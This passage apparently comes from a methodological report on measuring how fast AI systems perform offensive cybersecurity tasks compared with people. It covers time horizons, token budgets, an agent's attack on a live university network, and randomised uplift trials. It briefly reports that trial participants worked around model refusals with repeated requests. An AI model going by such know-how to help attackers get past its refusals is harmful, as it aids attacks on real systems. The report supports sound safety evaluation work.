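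The note says that consistency mattered most. That is right for METR's main purpose, measuring how quickly AI improves. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's time horizon would double, but the horizons would still grow at the same rate. A speed ratio, however, would be twice as large as it should be.

### Timed tasks and estimated tasks

Timing people is expensive. One of the METR paper's authors told the task contributor that METR had spent over $150,000 on human attempts. The paper's attempts took 2,529 hours, so each hour cost about $60. Timing five people on each of 20 forty-hour tasks would take up to 4,000 hours and cost about $240,000 at that rate. Security specialists may well charge more.

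Evaluators therefore estimate some of the human times, especially for long tasks. Kwa and colleagues used estimates for 21 of their 169 tasks. METR's later suite has about 230 tasks, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). The suite still mixes observed times with estimates.

The task contributor distrusts the estimates more than the measured times. Nobody METR timed completed the contributor's task, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest, but everyone who wrote a task had the same incentive. METR's data also list 18 hours for the easy version of this task and 10 hours for the hard one, which can hardly both be right.

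When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the tasks whose times were estimated, the trend barely changed, possibly because AI systems of the time failed nearly all of those tasks. If a model always fails a task, the fitted curve is almost the same whether the task takes a person 10 hours or 18. Errors in the estimates matter much more once models start to solve such tasks. A colleague of the January note's author similarly worried that a consistent error in the estimates for long tasks could have distorted how much AI progress seemed to accelerate in 2025.

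AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained exercises. For the rest it used expert estimates, which it says could be too high or too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model keeps that figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a useful check on the choice of models, but it doesn't detect errors in the human times.

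AISI relied on an estimate for its 32-step company network too. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* puts the human time for the whole attack at 14 hours and reports that the best AI run covered about 6 of those hours. Crediting partial runs this way makes use of attempts that would otherwise count only as failures. But it requires an estimate for each step as well as for the whole attack, and the step estimates can be wrong even if their total is right.

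Lyptus Research based the human times behind its three-hour horizon on professional judgement. The study's ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates for its 291 tasks, according to its report, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research.

This clearly improved on the AI-assisted estimates that Peters used in 2025. All the longer tasks in that earlier study came from CTF contests, and the new study added two benchmarks of flaws in real software. But a calibrated estimate is weaker evidence than a timed attempt, because it can easily leave out the time people spend looking in the wrong place.

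Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months is fairly close to AISI's 4.7 months, which is some evidence that cyber capability is growing at about this rate. The similarity is almost no evidence that either group has the right human times, because an error that changes every task's time by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

An evaluator can test experts' time estimates by asking them to estimate tasks that other people have already completed under timed conditions, without showing the experts the recorded times. Suppose the experts estimate 1, 2 and 4 hours for three tasks that took people 1.5, 3 and 6 hours. The estimates are too low by a factor of 1.5, so the evaluator could multiply the estimates for untimed tasks by 1.5. This works only if the error is similar for both groups of tasks. If experts underestimate long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, a correction based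 on short tasks will be too small for the long ones, so the evaluator needs to time at least a few long tasks.

### When models solve the longest tasks every time

The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well when AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI says that without that limit, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons.

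To find a 50% or 80% horizon, an evaluator needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. If the model never fails, the data fit a horizon of 20 hours as well as one of 200, so the evaluator can report only a lower bound.

Six tasks are also too few to set a firm lower bound on a model's success rate. A model that solves 61% of all 12-hour tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving six randomly chosen ones. To rule out a success rate below 80% with the same confidence, an evaluator would need the model to solve 14 out of 14 tasks, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. Ruling out a rate below 99% would take about 300 tasks, all solved, which agrees with the January note's estimate of how many varied tasks METR would need at each length. Running the same six tasks many more times would help little, because a model that solves a task once often solves it every time.

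METR has the same problem. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated and said it would have to design longer tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the old suites are now even less useful for telling the best systems apart.

Evaluators can still calculate speed ratios on tasks that a model always completes. In one respect this is easier, because the model needs no retries and its expected time is its average running time. Most of the uncertainty is then in the human time. Suppose two experts complete a task in 9 and 16 hours, which gives a geometric mean of 12, and an AI always completes it in about 1 hour. The speed ratio is about 12, but it would have been about 9 or 16 if the evaluator had timed only one of the experts.

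Longer tasks would restore the time horizon scale, but human times would be harder to collect. A forty-hour task would take people a week or more, with more chances to quit, fall ill or talk to a colleague. Evaluators could instead give people a fixed number of hours, as METR did for its machine learning tasks, and measure how long an AI takes to get as far. That would at least produce a usable result for everyone who stayed to the end.

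## Putting the human and the AI on equal terms

The times recorded for a person and an AI system on the same task may cover different things. The human time may include a lunch break, while the AI time may leave out the hour somebody spent reading the system's output. Before dividing one time by the other, the evaluator can list what each includes in a two-column table.

| | Person | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
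| Pauses | Meals, rest, interruptions | Queues, usage limits, outages |
| Workers | How many people, and the hours each worked | How many agents ran at once, and for how long |
| Tools and information | Software, accounts, briefing | The same, plus anything developers built in for this task |
| Attempts | Answers allowed, and whether the person hears which were wrong | The same, plus how many runs there were and which ones count |
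| Budget | Time limit and pay | Limits on time, money and computing |
| Human support | Help from organisers or colleagues | Set-up, rescue and checking |

Suppose a person completes a task in 8 elapsed hours and actively works for 5 of them. An AI system runs for 0.6 hours on the same task, but someone spends 0.5 hours setting it up and 1.0 hours checking its reports.

| Comparison | Person | AI side | Ratio |
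| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 8 hours elapsed | 0.6 hours running | 13 |
| Elapsed time, like for like | 8 hours | 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.1 hours | 3.8 |
| Person-hours | 5 hours | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 hours | 3.3 |

The raw ratio compares the person's whole day with only part of the AI's job. It also changes the most when models get faster. If a new model needed 0.3 hours, the raw ratio would double to 27, but the elapsed ratio would rise only to 4.4 and the person-hours ratio would stay at 3.3.

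Even 3.8 slightly overstates the AI's advantage, because the person's 8 hours include 3 hours of pauses, while the supervisor's 1.5 hours of work on the AI side include none. If the supervisor paused in the same proportion, those 1.5 hours would become 2.4, and the ratio would fall to 2.7.

Evaluators should report every adjustment beside the raw figure, and give the hours as well as the ratios so that readers can undo any adjustment they disagree with. The effect of each adjustment on the ratio depends on the order in which evaluators apply them. Adding the set-up time first lowers the ratio from 13.3 to 7.3, whereas adding the checking time first lowers it to 5.0.

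### Delays on the AI side

Delays to an AI system can disappear from a study's record, whereas people's breaks are easy to see. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a technical paper from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) limited each call to a model to 90 minutes. They re-ran every attempt that reached the limit, so their data include no such delays. This did no harm because they measured success against the amount of computing, not time. A timing study that did the same would understate the AI's time, just as it would understate a participant's time if it left out an afternoon lost to a failed internet connection.

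A 90-minute delay would raise the AI time in the example from 2.1 to 3.6 hours and cut the elapsed-time ratio from 3.8 to 2.2. Evaluators can leave out delays that the test equipment caused, but delays that an ordinary user of the AI service would also face belong in the elapsed time.

### The people behind the AI

How much set-up time to count for each task depends on how often someone has to repeat the set-up. If the half-hour of set-up in the example served ten similar tasks, only 0.05 hours would count toward each, and the elapsed-time and person-hours ratios would both be about 4.8. The months that developers spend building a general-purpose agent are more like a professional's training, so it is fair to leave both out, but work that prepares the agent for this particular target should count.

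Counting the time people spend supporting the AI changes the speed ratio most when the AI's own time is very short. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, by the developers of an agent called CAI, compares its times on 54 CTF tasks with those of people. The headline figure is that CAI is 3,600 times as fast, but the summed times give a ratio of 11. By category, the ratio ranges from 0.47 in cryptography to 938 in forensics. On the robotics tasks, CAI took under 7 minutes in total and people took 84 hours, a ratio of 741. Adding one hour of human set-up and checking would reduce that ratio to 75. The paper's cost comparison also leaves out human support, since it compares human wages with only the fees for using the AI models.

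Checking an AI's output can take much longer than the AI's run. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and receives many AI-assisted reports of possible security flaws. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says that assessing them takes "hours to days per issue" and that better reports take longer. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), the share of curl reports that described real flaws had risen above its level before AI-written reports became common, but the number of reports had also risen. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), another maintainer describes receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI, with many duplicates.

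If checking one report takes c hours and a share v of the reports are valid, then

checking time per valid report = c / v

If checking a report takes 3 hours, each valid report requires 5.5 hours of checking when 55% of reports are valid and 3.3 hours when 90.6% are. Better accuracy reduces this time, but never below c, the time needed to check one report. The 90.6% figure comes from the newsletter Resilient Cyber and covers 1,752 findings by Anthropic's Mythos model that independent security firms assessed. Checking all 23,019 of the model's findings at 3 hours each would take about 69,000 hours, or 38 years of work for one person.

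Running the AI again adds to this work. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that test networks for weaknesses, found that false reports accumulated over repeated runs and might make repeated testing impractical with some agents.

These figures come from defenders, who have to decide whether a flaw matters and how to fix it. An attacker can try exploiting it, at the risk of wasting time or alerting the target, so evaluators making a claim about attackers need to measure the checking that attackers would do. If an outside reviewer checks the human's reports as well as the AI's, evaluators have to count that review for both or for neither.

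### How many attempts count

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour university contest with 17 new capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which were also given to 12 combinations of agent software and AI model. The strongest combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32. The advanced agents needed about a fifth of the human teams' cumulative running time.

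Each human team entered once, while the best AI result was the best of 12 combinations. To compare a typical team with an AI system chosen beforehand, the researchers would have had to pick one combination before the contest. Running the other 11 also took time and money, which an attacker who did not know the best combination would have to spend.

The number of answers allowed per attempt also affects success rates. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt on five tests outside cybersecurity, and success rates were 1.11 to 1.71 times those for the first answer alone. On one test of hard academic questions, further answers added 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each was right, but only 9 when it did not. A person who gets only one answer, or no feedback, is doing a harder task. CTF tasks reduce this problem if the rules on wrong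 answers are the same for people and AI, because both can find out whether a secret string is correct.

### One person against many agents

One person usually follows one lead at a time, but an AI system can run many agents at once. Suppose a person needs 24 active hours to search a network, and eight agents working together finish the search in 1.5 hours. The agents are 16 times as fast by elapsed time, but they use 12 agent-hours, which is half the person's total. The elapsed-time ratio matters to a defender, while someone comparing costs needs the agent-hours and their price.

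How the agents are organized also affects the result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a fairly small model a budget of 100 agents on difficult tasks, some of them in cybersecurity. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and they beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried a team that large. Only the best team's result counted, which requires an automatic way to score every attempt. Without one, a person would have to compare ten results, and that time would have to be counted.

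Adding agents helps much more on some tasks than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed amount of computing among ten shorter runs instead of one long one, average success rose by 28 points on a set of medical questions. The gain was only 3 to 6 points on the three tests where each step built on earlier work in a software environment. Network attacks are probably more like those three tests, since an intruder has to get through one machine to reach the next.

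An evaluator should report the number of agents and how they worked together, and should not divide the result by the number of agents to get a speed "per agent". When costs are held equal, a human team may be the fair baseline for a large group of agents.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a live network

Lin and colleagues at Stanford University and Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the fullest comparison on a real network. They gave the ten professionals and the AI agents the same kind of virtual machine and a student-level account on the university's network of about 8,000 machines. They tested two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, one using only OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other using a mixture of models.

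The people had access for four days and worked for up to ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. This equalises working time but not elapsed time, because a person could spread the ten hours over all four days, or 96 hours. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025), by a co-author of the study, reports that only ARTEMIS was still submitting weaknesses after 8.5 hours.

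ARTEMIS has a supervising model that starts other agents to investigate particular machines. Up to eight of these sub-agents ran at once, with an average of 2.8. One participant noticed a promising server early but never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to such a server.

People and AI had unequal access even when they used identical machines. Eight of the ten people found a serious weakness through a graphical page that ARTEMIS struggled to operate. On an older server, people gave up when their browsers refused to load a page, but ARTEMIS could reach it with text commands. The people also had to keep notes on their reasoning as they worked, which the agents' instructions did not require.

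The software around a model mattered a great deal. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten people when it ran in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex and none in CyAgent. The researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing a run with the logs of one strong participant. If the ranked runs used that version, the AI had some help from a person who had already searched the same network.

ARTEMIS made false reports much more often than people did. The table uses the study's counts and hourly costs, and assumes the AI's costs were spread evenly over its run. The last row adds a hypothetical hour of checking per report, at $60 an hour.

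| | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | ARTEMIS with several models | Average person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 11 | 11 | 7.1 |
| Valid reports | 6 (55%) | 9 (82%) | 6.9 (97%) |
| Cost per hour | $18 | $59 | $60 |
| Cost per valid report | $30 | $66 | $87 |
| The same, with checking | $140 | $139 | $149 |

In ten hours, the stronger version therefore produced 1.3 times as many valid reports as the average person, and the cheaper one 0.9 times as many. Most of the cheaper version's cost advantage disappears once someone has to check each report. The $60 hourly rate is based on average American salaries, but the participants received $2,000 each, or about $290 per valid report.

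The stronger version of ARTEMIS ranked second by the study's score but third by number of valid reports, behind two people with 13 each. One of them, the overall winner, had a head start, which favours the human side by an unknown amount.

A member of the research team watched every agent run and could stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. Ten hours of running therefore took at least ten hours of a person's time. Jones describes ARTEMIS as working "without human oversight", which is true only in the sense that nobody directed it. An attacker who did not care about damage could do without the watcher, so the watcher's hours belong in the record of human time but not in a ratio for attackers. A company testing its own network would probably have to include them.

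Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistical hypothesis tests. Even if ARTEMIS were only as able as the ten professionals, it would have an 18% chance (2 in 11) of finishing first or second. The study is good evidence that a 2025 AI agent could compete with professionals on a real network, but it gives only a rough idea of which was better. It also doesn't give a speed ratio for an attack, because nobody measured how long each side took to reach the same result. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked.

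### AI performance at what budget?

An AI system's success rate and running time depend on how much computing it may use. Evaluators usually limit this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular tested models with 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

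Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(budget)

The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The increase in tokens is 4.6 doublings, so b would be about 5.4 percentage points. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

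AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* shows how the token budget affects time horizons. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models at the time, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The human times were the same at both budgets. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the measured rate of progress depends on the token limit too.

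Small token budgets hide success, especially on long tasks. The AISI researchers found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. No model completed the institute's 32-step company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. The study puts the human time for that network at roughly 20 hours, while AISI's earlier paper put it at 14. That difference alone would change a speed ratio by a factor of 1.4.

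A larger AI budget can lower the speed ratio even when it lets the AI solve more tasks. For example, ten tasks might each take a person 2 hours. With a small budget, an AI solves five of them in 10 minutes each. With a larger budget, it also solves three harder tasks in an hour each. Its average time on solved tasks rises from 10 to 29 minutes, so the speed ratio on those tasks falls from 12 to about 4. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the success rate beside the ratio and comparing budgets on the same tasks.

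The limit can also be a sum of money. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on the Cybench tasks. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10. The average cost per solved task rose only from $1.03 to $1.45, but each additional solved task cost about $4.60. These figures don't include the time of anyone who reviews the results.

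AISI suggests plotting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, at a range of budgets. This cost is high when the budget is too small to produce many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra computing mostly prolongs runs that will fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible choice for a claim about an attacker who wants value for money, but a state that badly wants to get into one network might spend far more.

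Giving both sides the same budget is also defensible, but it can heavily favor the AI. At $60 an hour, 8 hours of a person's work costs $480. The same money would pay for about 48 of AISI's 50-million-token runs, which cost about $10 each on average.

When the human and the AI get equal time, the length of the time limit can determine which one comes out ahead. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the original time limit on a set of computer tasks. Most of the gap between agent programs disappeared, which suggests that the slower programs had lacked time more than ability. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with expert human contestants on programming problems that have no perfect solution. On one problem with a contest record lasting several days, the agents led at first, but their progress flattened within a day while the people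 kept improving, and the top ten people overtook them.

The budget in the main comparison should match what the person or group in the claim could spend. The evaluator should also report results at smaller and larger budgets, so that readers can see whether the success rate was still rising at the largest budget tested.

### Should evaluators correct for slow people?

Budgets are also a problem for the human baseline, because people work at different speeds. Industrial engineers account for this by rating a worker's pace, and an evaluator could try the same.

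The case for rating is that slow participants, perhaps bored or out of practice, make AI look faster. In the example at the start of this section, if an observer rated the person's pace at 70%, the 5 active hours would become 3.5 and the person-hours ratio would fall from 3.3 to 2.3. If the participant really was slow, the lower ratio is more accurate for an ordinary professional.

Nobody can verify the 70%. Another observer might choose 90%, which gives a ratio of 3.0, and the recordings would not show who was right. In the live-network study, even the time people spent typing did not predict their success. Raters may also have an interest in the answer. A developer who wants a model to look less dangerous would benefit from calling the participants slow, and a company selling AI tools would benefit from calling them fast.

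Rating also requires the evaluator to know what pace is appropriate for the claim. Some criminals, like some participants, are bored and out of practice. If the claim is about those criminals, correcting the times of similar participants would replace a realistic baseline with an idealised one.

A better way to correct for pace is to have participants in different studies all attempt the same reference tasks under the same rules. These could be several short security exercises similar to the main tasks. If working professionals take a median of 60 minutes on them and the participants in a new study take 80, the evaluator can multiply the new group's 5 active hours by 60/80. This gives 3.75 hours and a person-hours ratio of 2.5, which the evaluator can report beside the unadjusted 3.3.

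When many people attempt overlapping sets of tasks, a statistical model can separate slow people from long tasks:

log Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the time person i takes on task j, aᵢ is higher for slower people, bⱼ is higher for longer tasks, and eᵢⱼ captures anything else, such as a lucky guess. The groups share the reference tasks because, without any shared tasks, we could not tell whether one group was slower or had longer tasks. Unfinished attempts need the same care here as in any other timing.

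One reference task would be too few. If a person's time on a single task is typically within a factor of 2 of the predicted time, the average over four tasks is typically within a factor of about 1.4, and over sixteen within about 1.2. The tasks have to stay private, or participants and AI models will learn the answers. At least one should be long, because someone who works quickly for an hour may still lose interest on the second day of a long task.

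The AI system should also perform the reference tasks. If it takes twice as long in one week as in another with the same settings, the service was probably slower that week, and the evaluator has measured the delay.

Evaluators who use reference tasks still have to choose which group sets the normal pace, because the tasks themselves cannot establish it. But evaluators can publish that group's times and other researchers can repeat the measurement, which isn't possible with an observer's impression of how hard someone was thinking. Ratings by eye therefore don't belong in the main ratio of an AI study, though an evaluator could still show how the result would change if the participants were 20% or 30% slower than the people in the claim.

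## Running a controlled trial of AI help in cyber tasks

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which randomly assigns participants to work with or without the AI. Apart from the AI, the two groups then differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

Medical researchers have run controlled trials for decades, but testing AI creates problems that testing a drug does not. Participants in the control group, who are supposed to work without the AI, can open a chatbot on their phones, and the developer can change the model during the trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about these problems for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The studies the practitioners discussed had a median of 110 participants and covered fields from biology to education.

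### Choosing the effect to estimate

Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator should specify in writing the participants, the task, the AI, what the control group gets instead, the time limit and the outcome. For example, a trial might estimate how much the share of novices who complete a particular exercise rises when they have eight hours' access to a particular AI agent instead of ordinary web search.

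Some people who have access to AI will barely use it. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the effect of access, because it cannot make anyone use the model. To support a claim about what a determined attacker could achieve, a trial needs participants who know the tool well and have a reason to use it. Paskov and colleagues quote a practitioner who says people often confuse how well participants use AI now with how well they would use it after a few years of practice.

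The same practitioner warned that a trial covers only the attack route its participants tried. Finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

### Assigning people at random

In a small trial, chance can easily produce uneven groups. If 10 of 40 participants are experts and the evaluator randomly splits the 40 into two groups of 20, there is a 27% chance that one group will get at least seven of the experts. The evaluator can prevent this by sorting participants by skill level first and randomising within each level. Some practitioners also sorted participants by experience with AI and randomised within those levels.

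In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 40 people into pairs, matched mainly on their experience of penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). They then randomly chose which member of each pair could use an AI agent. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.0004.

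Evaluators can also randomise teams or tasks. If participants share a classroom, people with AI may pass on what they learn to classmates in the control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends choosing units that fit the way people interact, such as whole classes. The cost is a loss of precision, because classmates tend to get similar results. If m people are in each class and the correlation between classmates' results is r, the sample is worth only

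number of people / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent participants. Ten classes of 15 people with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 63 people instead of 150.

In a crossover trial, each person does some tasks with AI and others without, so differences between people largely cancel out. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a crossover study of how developers repair security flaws, needed 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. A trial with two separate groups would need about 126, if medium has its usual definition of half a standard deviation. However, participants may learn something from the AI that helps them on later tasks without it, which would make the AI look less useful.

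### What the control group may use

"Without AI" is hard to define now that ordinary software contains AI. Yu and colleagues banned every service based on a large language model. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, banned generative AI for some tasks but allowed search engines, some of which use AI.

The choice affects both the speed ratio and its meaning. In this invented example, people with a new AI model take 5 hours:

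| What the control group has | Control group's time | Speed ratio | What the ratio measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI of any kind | 10 hours | 2 | The total effect of AI |
| Web search with AI summaries | 8 hours | 1.6 | What the model adds to ordinary search |
| An older AI model | 6 hours | 1.2 | What the new model adds to the old one |

The comparison in the last row is often the most relevant to a release decision, since attackers can already use older models. But if developers compare each model only with its predecessor, they may miss a large total change. If five releases each make people 1.2 times as fast as the previous one did, people end up about 2.5 times as fast. Keeping a control group without AI in at least some trials would let developers measure the total change.

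### Training the participants

People who have never used an AI agent may get little from it at first. In the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, participants watched a two-minute training video about the AI assistant. Poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than the limits of the model's reasoning did. Some participants who knew little about hacking puzzles but had a lot of AI experience scored competitively, while others who knew more about hacking but had little AI experience solved few puzzles.

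How much AI training participants need depends on the claim. A short introduction is enough for a claim about newcomers to AI, but a claim about attackers who use AI every day requires giving participants weeks of practice or recruiting people who already have it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, suggests training both groups to use AI. This lets the evaluator finish the training before assigning anyone to a group. If only the AI group were trained, people who found the training tedious might drop out of that group alone, leaving its remaining participants more patient on average than the control group.

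*Helpful or Harmful?* uses two training tasks as an entry test and excludes anyone who passes neither. In a trial with separate groups, the entry test should come before random assignment. If one group took it with AI and the other without, it would admit different kinds of people to each group.

### Checking who used AI

Paskov and colleagues report several ways to keep AI out of the control group. Evaluators can monitor participants, lend them restricted laptops, block websites and schedule the groups at different times. After the trial, they can also let participants admit to using AI without losing their pay. Bonuses for success make participants behave more like motivated attackers, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

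Some practitioners removed participants who broke the rules. This is risky because those participants may have turned to AI when they got stuck, and removing them makes the control group look more capable than it was. The main analysis should therefore keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

If the evaluator knows how many people in each group used AI, a simple correction gives the effect of using it:

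effect of using AI = difference in success rates / difference in rates of AI use

For example, 90% of the AI group and 20% of the control group might use AI, with overall success rates of 50% and 36%. Dividing the 14-point difference in success by the difference in AI use, 0.7, gives an effect of 20 points. This estimate applies to people whose use of AI depended on their assignment, and it assumes that assignment affects success only through AI use.

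Participants in a controlled trial know whether they have AI, and this can bias the results. Someone disappointed not to get AI may try less hard, which would exaggerate the uplift. Evaluators cannot hide the AI from participants, but they can hide each participant's group from the graders.

### How many people a trial needs

For a trial that compares success rates, the number of people in each group is roughly

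n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with AI, z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial needs 96 people per group to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 38%, and about 1,090 per group to detect a rise from 20% to 25%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's impact. At that level z₁ is 2.81, and the first trial would need 163 people per group.

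*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a trial run of its protocol, that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than seek statistical power. Watching a few people closely can show where they get stuck and whether the AI helps. But with too few participants, the margin of error on a speed ratio may be too wide for the ratio to mean much. A small pilot followed by a larger trial would allow researchers to both describe behaviour and estimate the speedup.

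### When the model changes during the trial

A practitioner planning a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. If participants needed 3 hours on average before the update and 5 hours after it, an overall average of 4 hours would describe neither version.

Evaluators can ask the provider for a fixed version of the model and record the version used in every session. Yu and colleagues name the exact releases of the agent software and the model. Running a downloadable model on the evaluator's own machines would keep the version from changing during the trial, though the claim might be about a different model. Evaluators should also spread both groups' sessions evenly over the trial, so that changes in the test network or in participants' general knowledge of AI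 don't affect one group more than the other.

### Why comparing finishers misleads

Even in a well-run trial, an evaluator who times only the people who succeed can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Without AI, two finish, each in 4 hours. With AI, the same two would take 2 hours each, four more would finish in 6 hours each, and the other four would still fail. The finishers' mean time is then 4 hours without AI and 4.7 hours with it, although AI slowed nobody down, because the second mean includes four slower people who would have failed without AI.

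The remedy is to analyse time to success for everyone assigned to each group. People who do not finish have censored times, and the evaluator keeps them in the calculation. In a real trial the two groups would contain different people, but with the same pattern of times in each, the evaluator could report any of these figures:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finishers' mean time (misleading) | 4 hours | 4.7 hours | 0.86 |
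| Time by which a fifth have finished | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 |
| Median time | More than 8 hours | 6 hours | More than 1.3 |
| Mean time spent, up to the limit | 7.2 hours | 6 hours | 1.2 |
| Hours worked per success | 36 hours | 10 hours | 3.6 |

All four measures that include every participant show that AI helped. Mean time up to the limit gives the lowest ratio, because it counts every failure as 8 hours in both groups. The evaluator should choose the main measure before the trial and publish a curve for each group showing the share that had finished by each hour.

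Finishers' times cannot even show whether AI sped up the people who would have finished without it. If AI never prevents anyone from finishing, two of the six finishers in the AI group would have finished anyway, but nobody could tell which two. AI doubled their speed if they were the two fastest, but slowed them from 4 hours to 6 if they were two of the slowest.

Even with everyone included, ten people per group would be too few. The log-rank test, a standard way to compare two sets of times with unfinished attempts, gives a p-value of about 0.11 for this example. How much a timing trial can detect depends mainly on the number of successes:

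successes needed = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / (ln h)²

Among people who have not yet finished the task, those with AI are h times as likely to finish in the next minute as those without it. If h is 2, the trial needs about 66 successes across the two groups. That takes about 130 participants if half of them succeed, or 330 if a fifth do.

### RAND's trial for AISI

The largest published randomised trial of AI help with attack tasks is probably the one RAND ran for AISI. From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. RAND reported results separately for novices and for technical participants.

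The participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that make up a complete operation. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The table gives completion results for the easiest chain and RAND's speed results for people who completed a challenge.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in completion rate with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
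| Speed of finishers with AI, compared with finishers without it | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

Neither the speed differences nor, in general, the completion differences were statistically significant, but AI may still have had an effect. If the two skill levels had equal numbers of people, each of the four groups had about 39. With a completion rate of 20% among novices without AI, an 18-point increase would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight reduction to a 38-point increase.

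The speed ratios are even weaker evidence, because they cover only finishers. If AI allowed more novices to finish, the additional finishers were probably among the slower ones, so 2.2 may understate how much AI sped up the novices who would have finished anyway. But with so few finishers, chance could have produced much of the difference in speed.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, instead of speeding up every step equally. An evaluator who recorded only the total time would have missed this pattern.

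Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. If the claim is about a public model, the result should include the time people lose to refusals, since ordinary attackers would lose it too. But RAND's figures may understate the uplift for a group with an unrestricted model.

### RAND's re-test with agents

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. RAND reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only minimally, when a process got stuck.

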